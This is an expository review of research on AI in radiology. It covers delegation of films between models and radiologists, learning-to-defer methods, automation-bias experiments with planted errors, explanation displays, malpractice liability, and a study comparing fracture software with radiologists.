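Alur and colleagues took eight networks from the leaderboard of a public competition and tested them on 500 chest films that eight radiologists had labelled from the image alone. The majority view of five radiologists served as the reference standard, and the other three were the readers under test. Each network gave a yes-or-no answer for each film, and a clustering program sorted the films into two groups by the similarity of their eight answers.

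Across all 500 films, the three radiologists and the eight networks were about equally good at detecting atelectasis. But one of the two groups of films contained 148 (29.6% of the total) on which every network had answered yes. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had atelectasis and 42 did not. The table shows how the radiologists did on these films, and what would have happened if their answers had replaced the networks' unanimous yes.

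| Radiologist | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms removed | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 42.9% | 18 | 17 | +1 |
| 2 | 72.6% | 47.6% | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| 3 | 93.4% | 19.0% | 8 | 7 | +1 |

On the films where the networks could not separate sick from healthy patients at all, all three radiologists could do so to some extent. Yet their overrides would have left accuracy almost unchanged or made it worse. The networks were right on 72% of these films, so to improve accuracy, a radiologist had to be more than 2.5 times as likely to overturn a false alarm as a right answer. The first radiologist was 2.7 times as likely, and the second 1.7 times.

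The formula in the fourth step uses the same answers to adjust a probability instead of overriding the networks. Atelectasis was present in 79% of patients when the first radiologist said yes and in 49% when the radiologist said no. An override treats that 49% as zero. Giving every patient in the group a probability of 72%, instead of a definite yes, cuts the squared error from 0.284 to 0.203. Using the first radiologist's answer as well cuts it to 0.187. Most of the improvement therefore comes from accounting for how often the networks are wrong in this group, and a smaller part comes from the radiologist's answer.

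The results for the other four conditions were similar but less certain. For consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) and pleural effusion, at least two of the three radiologists beat the networks on a sizeable minority of films, though not overall. For an enlarged heart and edema (fluid in the lung tissue), the pattern looked the same, but there was too little data to rule out chance.

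Agreement among models is thus a poor reason for a radiologist to leave a film unread. Eight networks gave the same answer on the atelectasis films and were wrong more than a quarter of the time, probably because they had learned from the same data. Their yes-or-no answers could not distinguish these films from one another, but the probabilities behind those answers might have separated some of the patients, and a better network might separate more. The reference standard also came from other radiologists looking at the same images, which may favour radiologists over networks.

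### When a reading is worth ten dollars

A radiologist who adds information also costs money. Agarwal and colleagues put both into one calculation, using the readings from their experiment. For each film, their policy chooses between the model alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the model's prediction. It takes the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = m × V + C.

V is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed cases, and m is the dollar cost of one missed case. A false alarm counts as half a missed case, which is consistent with the radiologists' own follow-up decisions. C is the cost of reading time, which is $10 for a radiologist, whether or not they see the model's prediction, and zero for the model. The policy uses only the model's prediction, so it treats all films with the same prediction alike.

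Paying a radiologist $10 to read a film is worthwhile only if the reading prevents at least 10/m missed cases, where m is the cost of a missed case in dollars. If a missed case costs $100, that is 10 missed cases per 100 films. For airspace opacity, the finding that Agarwal and colleagues analyse in most detail, radiologists reading alone caused harm equal to about 12.4 missed cases per 100 films. To earn their fee, they would have to be nearly perfect on films where the model does badly. The policy therefore gives almost every film to the model when a missed case costs less than $100.

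As the cost of a missed case rises, radiologists take part more often, but their share levels off at 51%. At that point $10 hardly matters, and the policy minimises harm. The other 49% stay with the model because it decides them at least as well as radiologists do, with or without its help. When the model is confident that a finding is absent, for example, it does better alone than radiologists do even with its help. When the model is uncertain, radiologists do better than it does, but seeing its prediction makes them worse, so most films sent to a radiologist are sent without it.

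The result is quite different for an ideal Bayesian reader, from whom there is no reason to hide the prediction. Above $100, the share of radiographs sent to this reader with the prediction rises steeply. But even at $10,000, 21% stay with the model alone, because the ideal reader would make the same decision as the model and spending the $10 would have no benefit.

For the real radiologists, the policy with the least harm causes less harm than reading every film without assistance and saves $4.90 per film in reading time. However, the model no longer outperformed most radiologists when the participants' own consensus was the reference standard, so its share of films would probably be smaller under that standard. The policy also considers one finding at a time. If a film goes to the model for opacity but to a radiologist for a possible fracture, the hospital still pays for the radiologist's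 reading.

### Training the model and the rule together

Agarwal and colleagues take the model as it is and look for the best rule to go with it. Learning to defer trains the two together. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, describe the aim with three functions. The model's diagnosis is m(X), based on the image X. The radiologist's is h(Z), based on Z, which may include the patient's history. The rule r(X) equals 1 if the film goes to the radiologist and 0 if the model keeps it. Training tries to minimise

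L(m, r) = P[(1 − r(X)) · m(X) + r(X) · h(Z) ≠ Y],

which is the share of patients who end up with a wrong answer, whoever gave it. The best rule hands over a film whenever the radiologist is at least as likely as the model to be right about it. A hospital with few radiologists can add a limit on the share of films that the rule may hand over.

Joint training lets the model specialise. If radiologists are good at fractures, the model can neglect fractures and improve on something else. But a network learns by small adjustments, and a count of wrong answers changes in jumps, so Mozannar and colleagues replace the count with a smooth substitute. The network spreads a total weight of 1 over the possible diagnoses and one extra option, handing over. The loss for each training film is

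−2 log(weight on the right diagnosis + weight on handing over, if the radiologist was right).

Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and the network assigns a probability of 0.3 to pneumonia, 0.2 to no pneumonia and 0.5 to handing the film to the radiologist. If the radiologist was right about this film, the loss is −2 log(0.3 + 0.5), or 0.45. If the radiologist was wrong, the loss is −2 log 0.3, or 2.41, and training pushes the network to find the pneumonia itself. But the network may never learn to read the films it hands over, so its answers on them could be very poor when no radiologist is available. Mozannar and colleagues reduce this risk by adding an ordinary loss term that rewards the network for right answers on every film.

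*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* applies the idea to the readings from the 227 radiologists, keeping the model fixed and training a rule to choose between the model and the radiologist. On 14 findings, the model alone was right in 92.0% of answers, radiologists alone in 91.9%, and radiologists with the model's predictions in 92.3%. A rule that could choose only between the model and the unassisted radiologist reached 92.0%, the same as the model alone. When the rule could also choose the assisted radiologist, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the rule assigned about 62% of the cases to the model.

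This looks like a strong argument for assisted reading, and it conflicts with the policy of Agarwal and colleagues, which seldom uses it. But one of the best rules used only the name of the finding. It assigned all fractures to one kind of reader and all effusions to another, regardless of the patient, so its gain cannot come from recognising difficult films. The "radiologist" was also a pooled answer from up to ten people, because too few films had readings from the same person. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the rule would work in a hospital, where one radiologist would read each film.

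### What a choice between readers leaves out

Delegation uses either the model's answer or the radiologist's, but sometimes the right answer depends on information from both. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) constructs an extreme case in which four equally common diagnoses depend on two yes-or-no facts. The model can see one on the scan, and only the radiologist knows the other, from the patient's history. Each can narrow the diagnosis down to two possibilities and then has to guess, so each is right half the time. No rule that uses the scan to choose between them can do better than 50%. A model that receives the radiologist's fact as an extra input is right every time.

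Pugnana and colleagues propose asking the expert for information instead of a decision. One model uses only the scan, and a second also uses the expert's input. The system asks the expert only when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many questions the expert has time to answer.

Real chest films fall between this example and a case for pure delegation. Statistically combining the radiologist's and the model's assessments did slightly better than the model alone, so using both can help. Software could combine them, which would spare radiologists the step they find hard. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that people may answer differently once they know a formula will adjust what they report. For example, a radiologist who expects the software to weaken a warning might exaggerate it.

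### When patients or readers change

A delegation rule reflects the patients and radiologists in the data used to develop it. Alur and colleagues assume that the mix of patients stays the same, which hospitals cannot count on. In a hypothetical example, a low score from the model is five times as common in patients without an opacity as in those with one. If 15% of all patients have an opacity, about 3% of those with a low score do. If a pneumonia outbreak raises the share of all patients with an opacity to 40%, nearly 12% of those with a low score have one. The rule still leaves these patients' radiographs to the model because a low score looks the same as before, although the share with a missed opacity has more than tripled.

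The hospital may not notice, because nobody is reading those films. It can guard against this by sending a random sample of them to radiologists, but that reduces the savings.

Models can also be less reliable for some patients than for others. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, train separate models for groups such as men and women, along with a rule that can use any of these models, the clinician, or a combination. Their system did better than the alternatives on chest films, mammograms and skin images, both overall and after a penalty for unequal results between groups. But the clinicians were simulated, and on chest films they were right 95% of the time, with errors that fell at random. Real radiologists find some films harder than others, and a good rule has to learn which ones, which it can't do from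 random errors.

Radiologists' performance also varies, even within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity of 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. To test a rule that adapts to such changes, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist who tires over the working week and used the rule to divide CheXpert radiographs between this radiologist and a model. The average AUC over 14 findings was 0.792 with a fixed rule and 0.837 with one that varied by time of day. A rule that also tracked whether the radiologist's recent answers had been right did no better, at 0.836.

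The gain would probably be smaller in practice. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of fatigue from a study of trainee radiologists but exaggerated it to make differences between the rules easier to see. They warn that a hospital could use records of each radiologist's mistakes to monitor staff.

Individual radiologists also differ. Agarwal and colleagues fitted their policy to the average of their participants, but nearly half of the participants became more accurate with the predictions, and a policy fitted only to them might show the predictions more often. On the atelectasis films, letting the second radiologist overrule the networks would have produced nine fewer right answers, while letting the first or third do so would have produced one more. To fit a rule to one radiologist, a hospital would need that person's readings of many films with a reliable reference standard, and it would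 have to repeat this as staff and software change.

### Films that nobody reads

Delegation would also change the radiologists' work. Under the policy of Agarwal and colleagues, they would see few films that the model confidently classifies as clear, and many on which its prediction is uncertain. The 227 radiologists read unfiltered films, so their results may not apply under delegation. Agarwal and colleagues note that delegation may change how difficult readers expect a case to be. A radiologist who knows that the easy films are gone might, for instance, suspect disease more readily. Over the years, radiologists might also lose practice at recognising a normal chest, and trainees might never get enough of it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. A hospital could keep some easy films for practice, but radiologists would then have more films to read.

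If the model misses a disease on a film that nobody has read, it is unclear who should be held responsible. Alur and colleagues caution that human decision-makers can be essential for accountability even where a model predicts well. Mou and colleagues want experts to remain able to override the model, but this protects a patient only if somebody looks at the film. The model also checks for far fewer findings than a radiologist does. In the 227-radiologist experiment, it covered only a small fraction of the more than 100 findings that the radiologists assessed, and the rest would go unreported on an unread film. Some breast-screening trials instead have at least one radiologist read every mammogram and use an AI score to decide whether a second should read it too.

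## Radiologists shown wrong AI results

A radiologist who reads every image protects patients from an AI model's mistakes only if the radiologist notices them. A good model makes too few mistakes on an ordinary set of images to study, so some researchers choose the answers themselves, make some of them wrong, and show them to radiologists as the output of an AI program.

### Planted errors on chest films

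In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs four times, with at least a month between sessions. Biopsy had confirmed lung cancer in half of the patients, and CT had shown no nodule or mass in the others. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT.

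The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each film, and the experimenter read it aloud. Atalay, a chest radiologist, had chosen these results, which were the same in all three sessions, but the radiologists believed that a different program, with an AUC above 0.85, had produced them each time. The results were right for 78 patients, but four patients with cancer were labeled "Normal" and eight healthy patients "Abnormal".

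The instructions changed between sessions. In one session the experimenter said that the AI result would be deleted, and in the other two that it would be kept on file. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area on films labelled "Abnormal". One radiologist realised that the cover story was false, so the analysis included only the other five.

| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "Normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI wrongly said "Abnormal" |
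|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The first row shows how the radiologists had judged the same films without AI. They had missed almost none of the four cancers, but they missed between a fifth and a third when the AI wrongly labeled those films "Normal". On the 78 films the AI got right, they did better with it than without it.

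Keeping the AI result on file made the radiologists somewhat more likely to go along with a false alarm (p = 0.03). It may also have made them miss more cancers, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suspect that agreeing feels safer when there is a record of any disagreement. The effect is small compared with that of the wrong result itself, which raised false alarms by 29 percentage points even when it would not be kept on file.

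The boxes seemed to reduce missed cancers on four films, which is odd because those films had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on other films and left them more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the films for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the result.

With five readers and four missed cancers, each figure in the middle column is based on only 20 readings. The 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The direction of the result does match a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, cited by Bernstein and colleagues, which used mammograms on which detection software had missed a cancer. Readers without the software recognised 46% of these cases as cancer, while readers who had it recognised only 21%.

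### When following a wrong answer is reasonable

A radiologist can follow a wrong answer without automation bias, because a good program's output deserves some weight. The pretend program labelled 41 of the 45 cancers and 8 of the 45 healthy patients "Abnormal". "Abnormal" was therefore about five times as common with cancer as without it, and "Normal" was about nine times as common without cancer as with it. If the program's mistakes were unrelated to the radiologist's, a radiologist who thought cancer 50% likely should have raised that estimate to 84% after "Abnormal" and lowered it to 10% after "Normal".

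The radiologists disagreed about the films of the eight healthy patients even without AI. A radiologist who was unsure had good reason to order a CT after seeing the AI result "Abnormal", so the rise in false alarms is weak evidence of bias. The four cancers were much easier to see. A radiologist who was 95% sure of a cancer should still have thought it 67% likely after seeing "Normal", and ordered the CT. The extra missed cancers are therefore better evidence that some radiologists trusted the program too much.

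Agarwal and colleagues found that readers gave the model too little weight on average (automation neglect), but they may still have given it far too much on some films. The displays also differed, since a reader shown "Normal" is given a verdict that a reader shown a probability of 0.30 has to reach alone.

### How far experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which runs from clearly harmless findings to near-certain cancer. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

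| Experience | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Implied accuracy on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The AI's suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists matched that accuracy. They found the right category for almost half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, but they also overrode about 18% of the right suggestions, so their good and bad overrides nearly cancelled out.

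Dratsch and colleagues compared how radiologists rated mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and when it was wrong. They did not have the same radiologists rate the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions without AI, so some of the errors may have had nothing to do with the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the radiologists believed they were using a new AI product, and they may treat software they use every day differently. The radiologists also saw a wrong suggestion on almost every third mammogram, far more often than they would expect from a good program.

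*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave the lowest possible rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

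Experience therefore protected readers much better here than in the mammography experiment, possibly because a false mark points to something the reader can examine. An expert who knows what a harmless widening of an artery looks like can recognise it and dismiss the mark. But when the AI misses a disease, no mark prompts the reader to look again.

### The mistakes of a real program

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on actual errors made by Lunit, a commercial AI program. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 mammograms showing cancers that the program had missed and 14 from healthy women on which it had marked something.

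For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For healthy women whose scans the AI wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the marks seem to have made the readers less suspicious.

That second result is the opposite of the chest-film pilot's, and the display may explain the difference. The program gave each mark a score from 0 to 100 and showed every mark that scored at least 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on her mammogram without AI, but only two did with it. A score of 35 out of 100 may reassure an already worried reader, which the word "Abnormal" cannot do. The readers were also seeing the mammograms for the second time, which may have made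 them more cautious about recalling women.

Eye tracking showed that, for cancers the program had missed, readers paused on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the readers' missed cancers to this difference, but a drop of about 6% can hardly account for the whole fall in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

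AuntMinnie reports that Taib and colleagues want companies to set their thresholds so that the AI misses fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. But more marks can slow reading, which took a median of 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. And with a specificity of 39%, readers still wanted to recall most of the healthy women in this difficult group.

Nearly half of the 60 mammograms had an AI error, so the experiment provides little evidence of the program's overall effect. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) used a similar display on mammograms of 75 women with breast cancer and 75 without, and the readers' average AUC was higher with AI. Readers' results could still be worse with AI on the cancers it misses, even if they are better overall.

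It is also uncertain how radiologists behave when AI errors are rare. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that radiologists used to a good program might overlook a decline in its performance after a software update to the program or the mammography machine. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its program on a separate set of its own cases.

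Readers don't always defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined second readers who received a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. In a Stockholm trial, according to DOTmed, radiologists recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by a radiologist. Despite this scepticism, final accuracy in the double-reading study was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because the AI's threshold was poorly set and produced more false alarms.

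### Boxes and heatmaps

A radiologist should find it easier to spot a program's wrong answer if the program shows what led to it. Two experiments on chest X-rays seem to give conflicting results on whether this works.

A 2024 study in the journal Radiology gave 220 physicians eight X-rays each, with advice from a simulated AI that was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, while others saw a typical example of the suggested disease next to the patient's X-ray. The boxes led physicians to side with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, 92.8% of diagnoses were correct with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, 23.6% were correct with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could be due to chance.

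In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had 113 US radiologists look for lung lesions on 50 films. All of them saw the model's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the score. The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 79.1% to 83.8%. Sensitivity was 90.4% in both groups, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms.

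The improvement came from radiologists following more of the model's right predictions, even though they overruled fewer of its wrong ones. With heatmaps, they followed 82.1% of the right predictions, against 72.4% without, and overruled 50.8% of the wrong ones, against 57.7%. The published figures imply that the model was right on 45 of the 50 films, so each radiologist with heatmaps followed about 4.4 more right predictions and about 0.3 more wrong ones on average.

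The two experiments are therefore consistent. Marking an area makes people more likely to agree with the model, which helps as long as the model is usually right. If radiologists always responded to heatmaps as they did in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, heatmaps would raise plain accuracy for any model that is right more than about 42% of the time. But radiologists would also catch slightly fewer of the model's errors. This loss is uncertain because the experiment included only five wrong predictions, and it could be larger for errors that look more convincing.

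The design of the explanation also matters. In the 2024 experiment, radiologists on the research team drew the boxes by hand to imitate a good AI system, even when the advice was wrong, so a box can look as convincing on a wrong answer as on a right one. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations improved people's performance when they were as correct as the AI's answer, and harmed it when, for example, a right answer came with an explanation full of mistakes. A useful explanation therefore has to have flaws the reader can notice when the AI's answer is wrong.

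Senoner and colleagues also ran their experiment with factory workers who checked circuit boards for defects. Heatmaps did help these workers catch the model's errors. They overruled 96.9% of its wrong predictions with heatmaps and 86.4% without. The workers could compare the coloured spot with a picture of a faultless board, but a radiologist has no faultless picture of the same patient's chest. Pesapane points out that a heatmap shows where the model found something but not why, and that it can make a wrong answer more convincing.

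In an experiment that Pesapane led, heatmaps seemed to halve how often radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations, first alone, then with an AI's suggested categories, and finally with heatmaps as well. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the categories up or down by one. When radiologists saw an altered category before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. Among the least experienced, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, and the most experienced still followed about one in six altered suggestions.

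The result may not apply to a model's own errors. The researchers changed the category, but the heatmap presumably still came from the unaltered model, so a faint heatmap next to an alarming category would have revealed the change. When a model makes a real mistake, the heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation and may support it. The heatmaps also came in the third round, after the radiologists had read each examination twice.

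Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before opening the AI's output. The experiment offers little support for this as a safeguard. When radiologists gave a first answer before seeing the AI's altered category, the AI still led them to a wrong revision 33.9% of the time, almost as often as it misled them when they saw its category first. Writing down a first answer does at least let a hospital see what the AI changed and look for harmful revisions.

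### Showing when the model is unsure

A program can indicate how much to trust its answer instead of explaining it. Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. But middling probabilities made the 227 radiologists less accurate, perhaps because they had to interpret the numbers themselves.

Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a newer design for mammography AI. Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented the research at the society's conference that ended on December 3, 2026. Their program sorts its predictions into three zones: reliable positives, reliable negatives, and uncertain predictions. In the uncertain zone, it instructs radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

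| Reading | Sensitivity | Share of negative readings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| With standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| With the three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

The article's summary gives the last sensitivity as 93%. The gain is large either way, and the researchers found no statistically significant change in specificity or AUC. The last column shows how unusual the test cases were. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so more than 99% of negative readings would be right even if the reader called every woman healthy. Bahl says larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations are still needed.

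The zones resemble delegation, except that a radiologist still looks at every image. They should help most where the program correctly flags its result as uncertain. A cancer the program confidently places in the negative zone could be harder to catch than before, because the radiologist now sees a negative result labeled as reliable. To test this, researchers would have to report radiologists' sensitivity separately for those cancers.

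A confidence figure is useless if it is unrelated to whether the AI is right. In the 2024 Radiology experiment, the simulated AI displayed a confidence between 65% and 94%, which the researchers had drawn at random. These figures had no detectable effect on how sure the physicians were of their diagnoses. Physicians may ignore such figures in general, or they may have noticed that these were uninformative.

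### What a disagreement can cost in court

Some radiologists may follow an AI result they think is wrong because a mistaken override could be used against them in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a November Axios article (Bettelheim, 2026), reports on mock-jury research led by Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest-film pilot. The study appeared in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025.

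AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the design. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing over a missed brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case:

- no AI was involved;
- the AI also missed the abnormality;
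- the AI also missed it, and the participant learned that 1% of its all-clear results are wrong;
- the AI found the abnormality;
- the AI found it, and the participant learned that 50% of its alarms are false.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain-bleed case, 56% of participants sided against the radiologist when there was no AI. The figure was 50% when the AI also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the AI found it. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the disease. Telling participants the AI's error rates made them more lenient. When the radiologist and the AI both missed the bleed, only a third sided against the radiologist if told that 1% of the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

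Suppose a radiologist considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, and so orders a follow-up scan when the chance of disease is above 10%. The AI flags a film, and after examining the area she puts the chance of disease at 9%. Considering only the patient's interest, she would order nothing. But suppose she also considers her own legal risk, so that a miss becomes worse in proportion to her chance of losing in court. If that chance rises from 56% to 72.9%, a miss becomes 1.3 times as bad. Her threshold then falls to about 8%, and she orders the scan, although ten out of eleven such patients don't have the disease.

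The same calculation works in reverse when the AI finds nothing. If a jury is less likely to blame a radiologist for missing what the AI also missed, her threshold rises to about 11%, or to 16% with the lower figure of one third, so she has less reason to pursue a faint suspicion of her own. These shifts are modest, and they are overestimates if a miss is bad for reasons besides the lawsuit. But an AI alarm in the patient's record might also make a lawsuit more likely, and a mock trial cannot measure that.

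In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, who worked on both of Bernstein's studies, describes the incentive to agree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." This caution leads to further tests and worry for patients. An unnecessary scan rarely leads to a lawsuit, so radiologists have no comparable incentive to overrule AI when it flags something.

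The chest-film pilot comes closest to a test on radiologists. They agreed with the AI's false alarms 5.5 percentage points more often when its result was kept on file, even though they faced no legal risk. The effect might be larger if they faced real consequences, but nobody has measured this.

Radiologists may be blamed less for a miss if they read the scan twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. In a second study, published in Nature Health in March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 people a version of the brain-bleed case in which the AI found the bleed and the radiologist missed it. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both times. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help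 a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality, and reading every scan twice takes time.

All of these participants judged a short written case in which a patient was harmed. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims are settled. In some countries, the opinion of a court-appointed medical expert largely decides the case. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 248 German physicians, as well as 1,202 US and 1,358 German adults, to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

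When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups found it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it. On a seven-point scale, the German physicians gave rejecting it an average rating of 5.31 and accepting it 6.03. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice was judged no worse than accepting it. Disagreeing with AI therefore seems to be riskiest for a doctor when other doctors would do what the AI advises. This may well apply to an AI alarm on a scan, since doctors commonly order another test after a suspicious finding.

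Bettelheim reports that there are still few legal precedents for radiologists who work with AI. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians when an AI product harms a patient, and for rules requiring AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and carry adequate liability insurance.

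## Commercial tools and who was right when radiologist and software disagreed

Planted errors show how radiologists respond when an AI program is wrong. They can't show how often a disagreement in ordinary work means that the program is wrong, because the researchers fix that in advance. To find out, researchers have to count real disagreements between radiologists and a commercial program. On a yes-or-no question, one side of every disagreement must be wrong, so

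share of discordant cases in which the radiologist is right = errors only the AI makes / (errors only the AI makes + errors only the radiologist makes).

The share therefore depends on the program as much as on the radiologist.

### Fractures in a Budapest emergency department

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists' reports with the output of BoneView, a commercial program for detecting fractures. The X-rays came from emergency patients at Semmelweis University in Budapest during two periods. In the first, from 1 to 16 November 2023, the radiologists worked without the program, and the researchers ran it on the stored X-rays afterwards. In the second, from 1 to 13 February 2024, the radiologists could look at the program's output while writing their reports, but didn't have to. In both periods, a resident read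 each X-ray first and a specialist then checked the reading.

A musculoskeletal radiologist with nine years' experience set the reference standard without access to clinical information. The researchers counted each fracture, and each examination without a fracture, as one case. They published the totals and the number of fractures that only one side found. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

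| | November, radiologists without AI | February, radiologists with optional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 955 | 959 |
| Cases | 1,174 | 1,143 |
| AI alone right | 1,065 (90.7%) | 1,075 (94.1%) |
| Radiologists right | 1,085 (92.4%) | 1,067 (93.4%) |
| Discordant cases | 182 | 144 |
| Only the AI right | 81 (63 fractures, 18 without fracture) | 76 (57 fractures, 19 without fracture) |
| Only the radiologists right | 101 (71 fractures, 30 without fracture) | 68 (37 fractures, 31 without fracture) |
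| Both wrong | 8 | 0 |

In February, the AI was right in 1,075 cases and the radiologists in 1,067. The cases both got right count equally toward each total, so the difference of 8 comes from the 144 discordant cases. The AI was therefore right in 76 of those and the radiologists in the other 68.

The February gap of eight, in the software's favour, could easily be due to chance. If radiologists and software were equally good, each would be right in an average of 72 of the 144 disagreements, with a standard deviation of 6, and a split at least as uneven as 76 to 68 would occur more than half the time. The November gap of 20, in the radiologists' favour, could also be due to chance (p = 0.159). Radiologists were right in 55% of the disagreements in November and 47% in February, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 50%.

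The score was even, but the kinds of mistake differed. The February reports missed 20 more fractures than the AI alone (57 against 37) and raised 12 fewer false alarms (19 against 31). The difference in missed fractures is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the difference in false alarms is not significant (p is about 0.12). Gurabi and colleagues suspect that the radiologists reported a fracture only when they were confident and dismissed the AI's more ambiguous suggestions.

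Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, as the 227 chest-film radiologists' decisions implied, the February reports did as much harm as 66.5 missed fractures and the AI alone as much as 52.5, so leaving the AI's answers unchanged would have been better.

The difference almost disappears when patients are counted instead of fractures. The published percentages imply that, of the 405 February patients with at least one fracture, the radiologists failed to find any fracture in 20 and the AI in 18. Among the 554 without a fracture, the radiologists raised 14 false alarms and the AI 16. Each therefore made 34 mistakes in all. Many of the fractures the radiologists missed must have been additional ones in patients they already knew had a fracture. Such patients aren't told that nothing is broken, but a missed second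 fracture can still need its own treatment.

### Did the program help the Budapest radiologists?

Radiologists found 89.0% of fractures in November and 90.0% in February, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.615). According to the abstract, the share of positive readings that were right "increased with AI support", but it rose only from 96.3% to 96.4%.

The AI's own sensitivity changed much more between the two periods, from 87.8% to 93.5% (p = 0.0008). Gurabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the program became more effective in routine use. That is hard to believe, since a radiologist's reading of a film doesn't change the program's output on it. The February fractures may have been easier to see, or the reference standard may have ended up closer to the AI's answers. If the fractures were easier, radiologists should have found more of them even without help, so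 any benefit from the AI would be even smaller.

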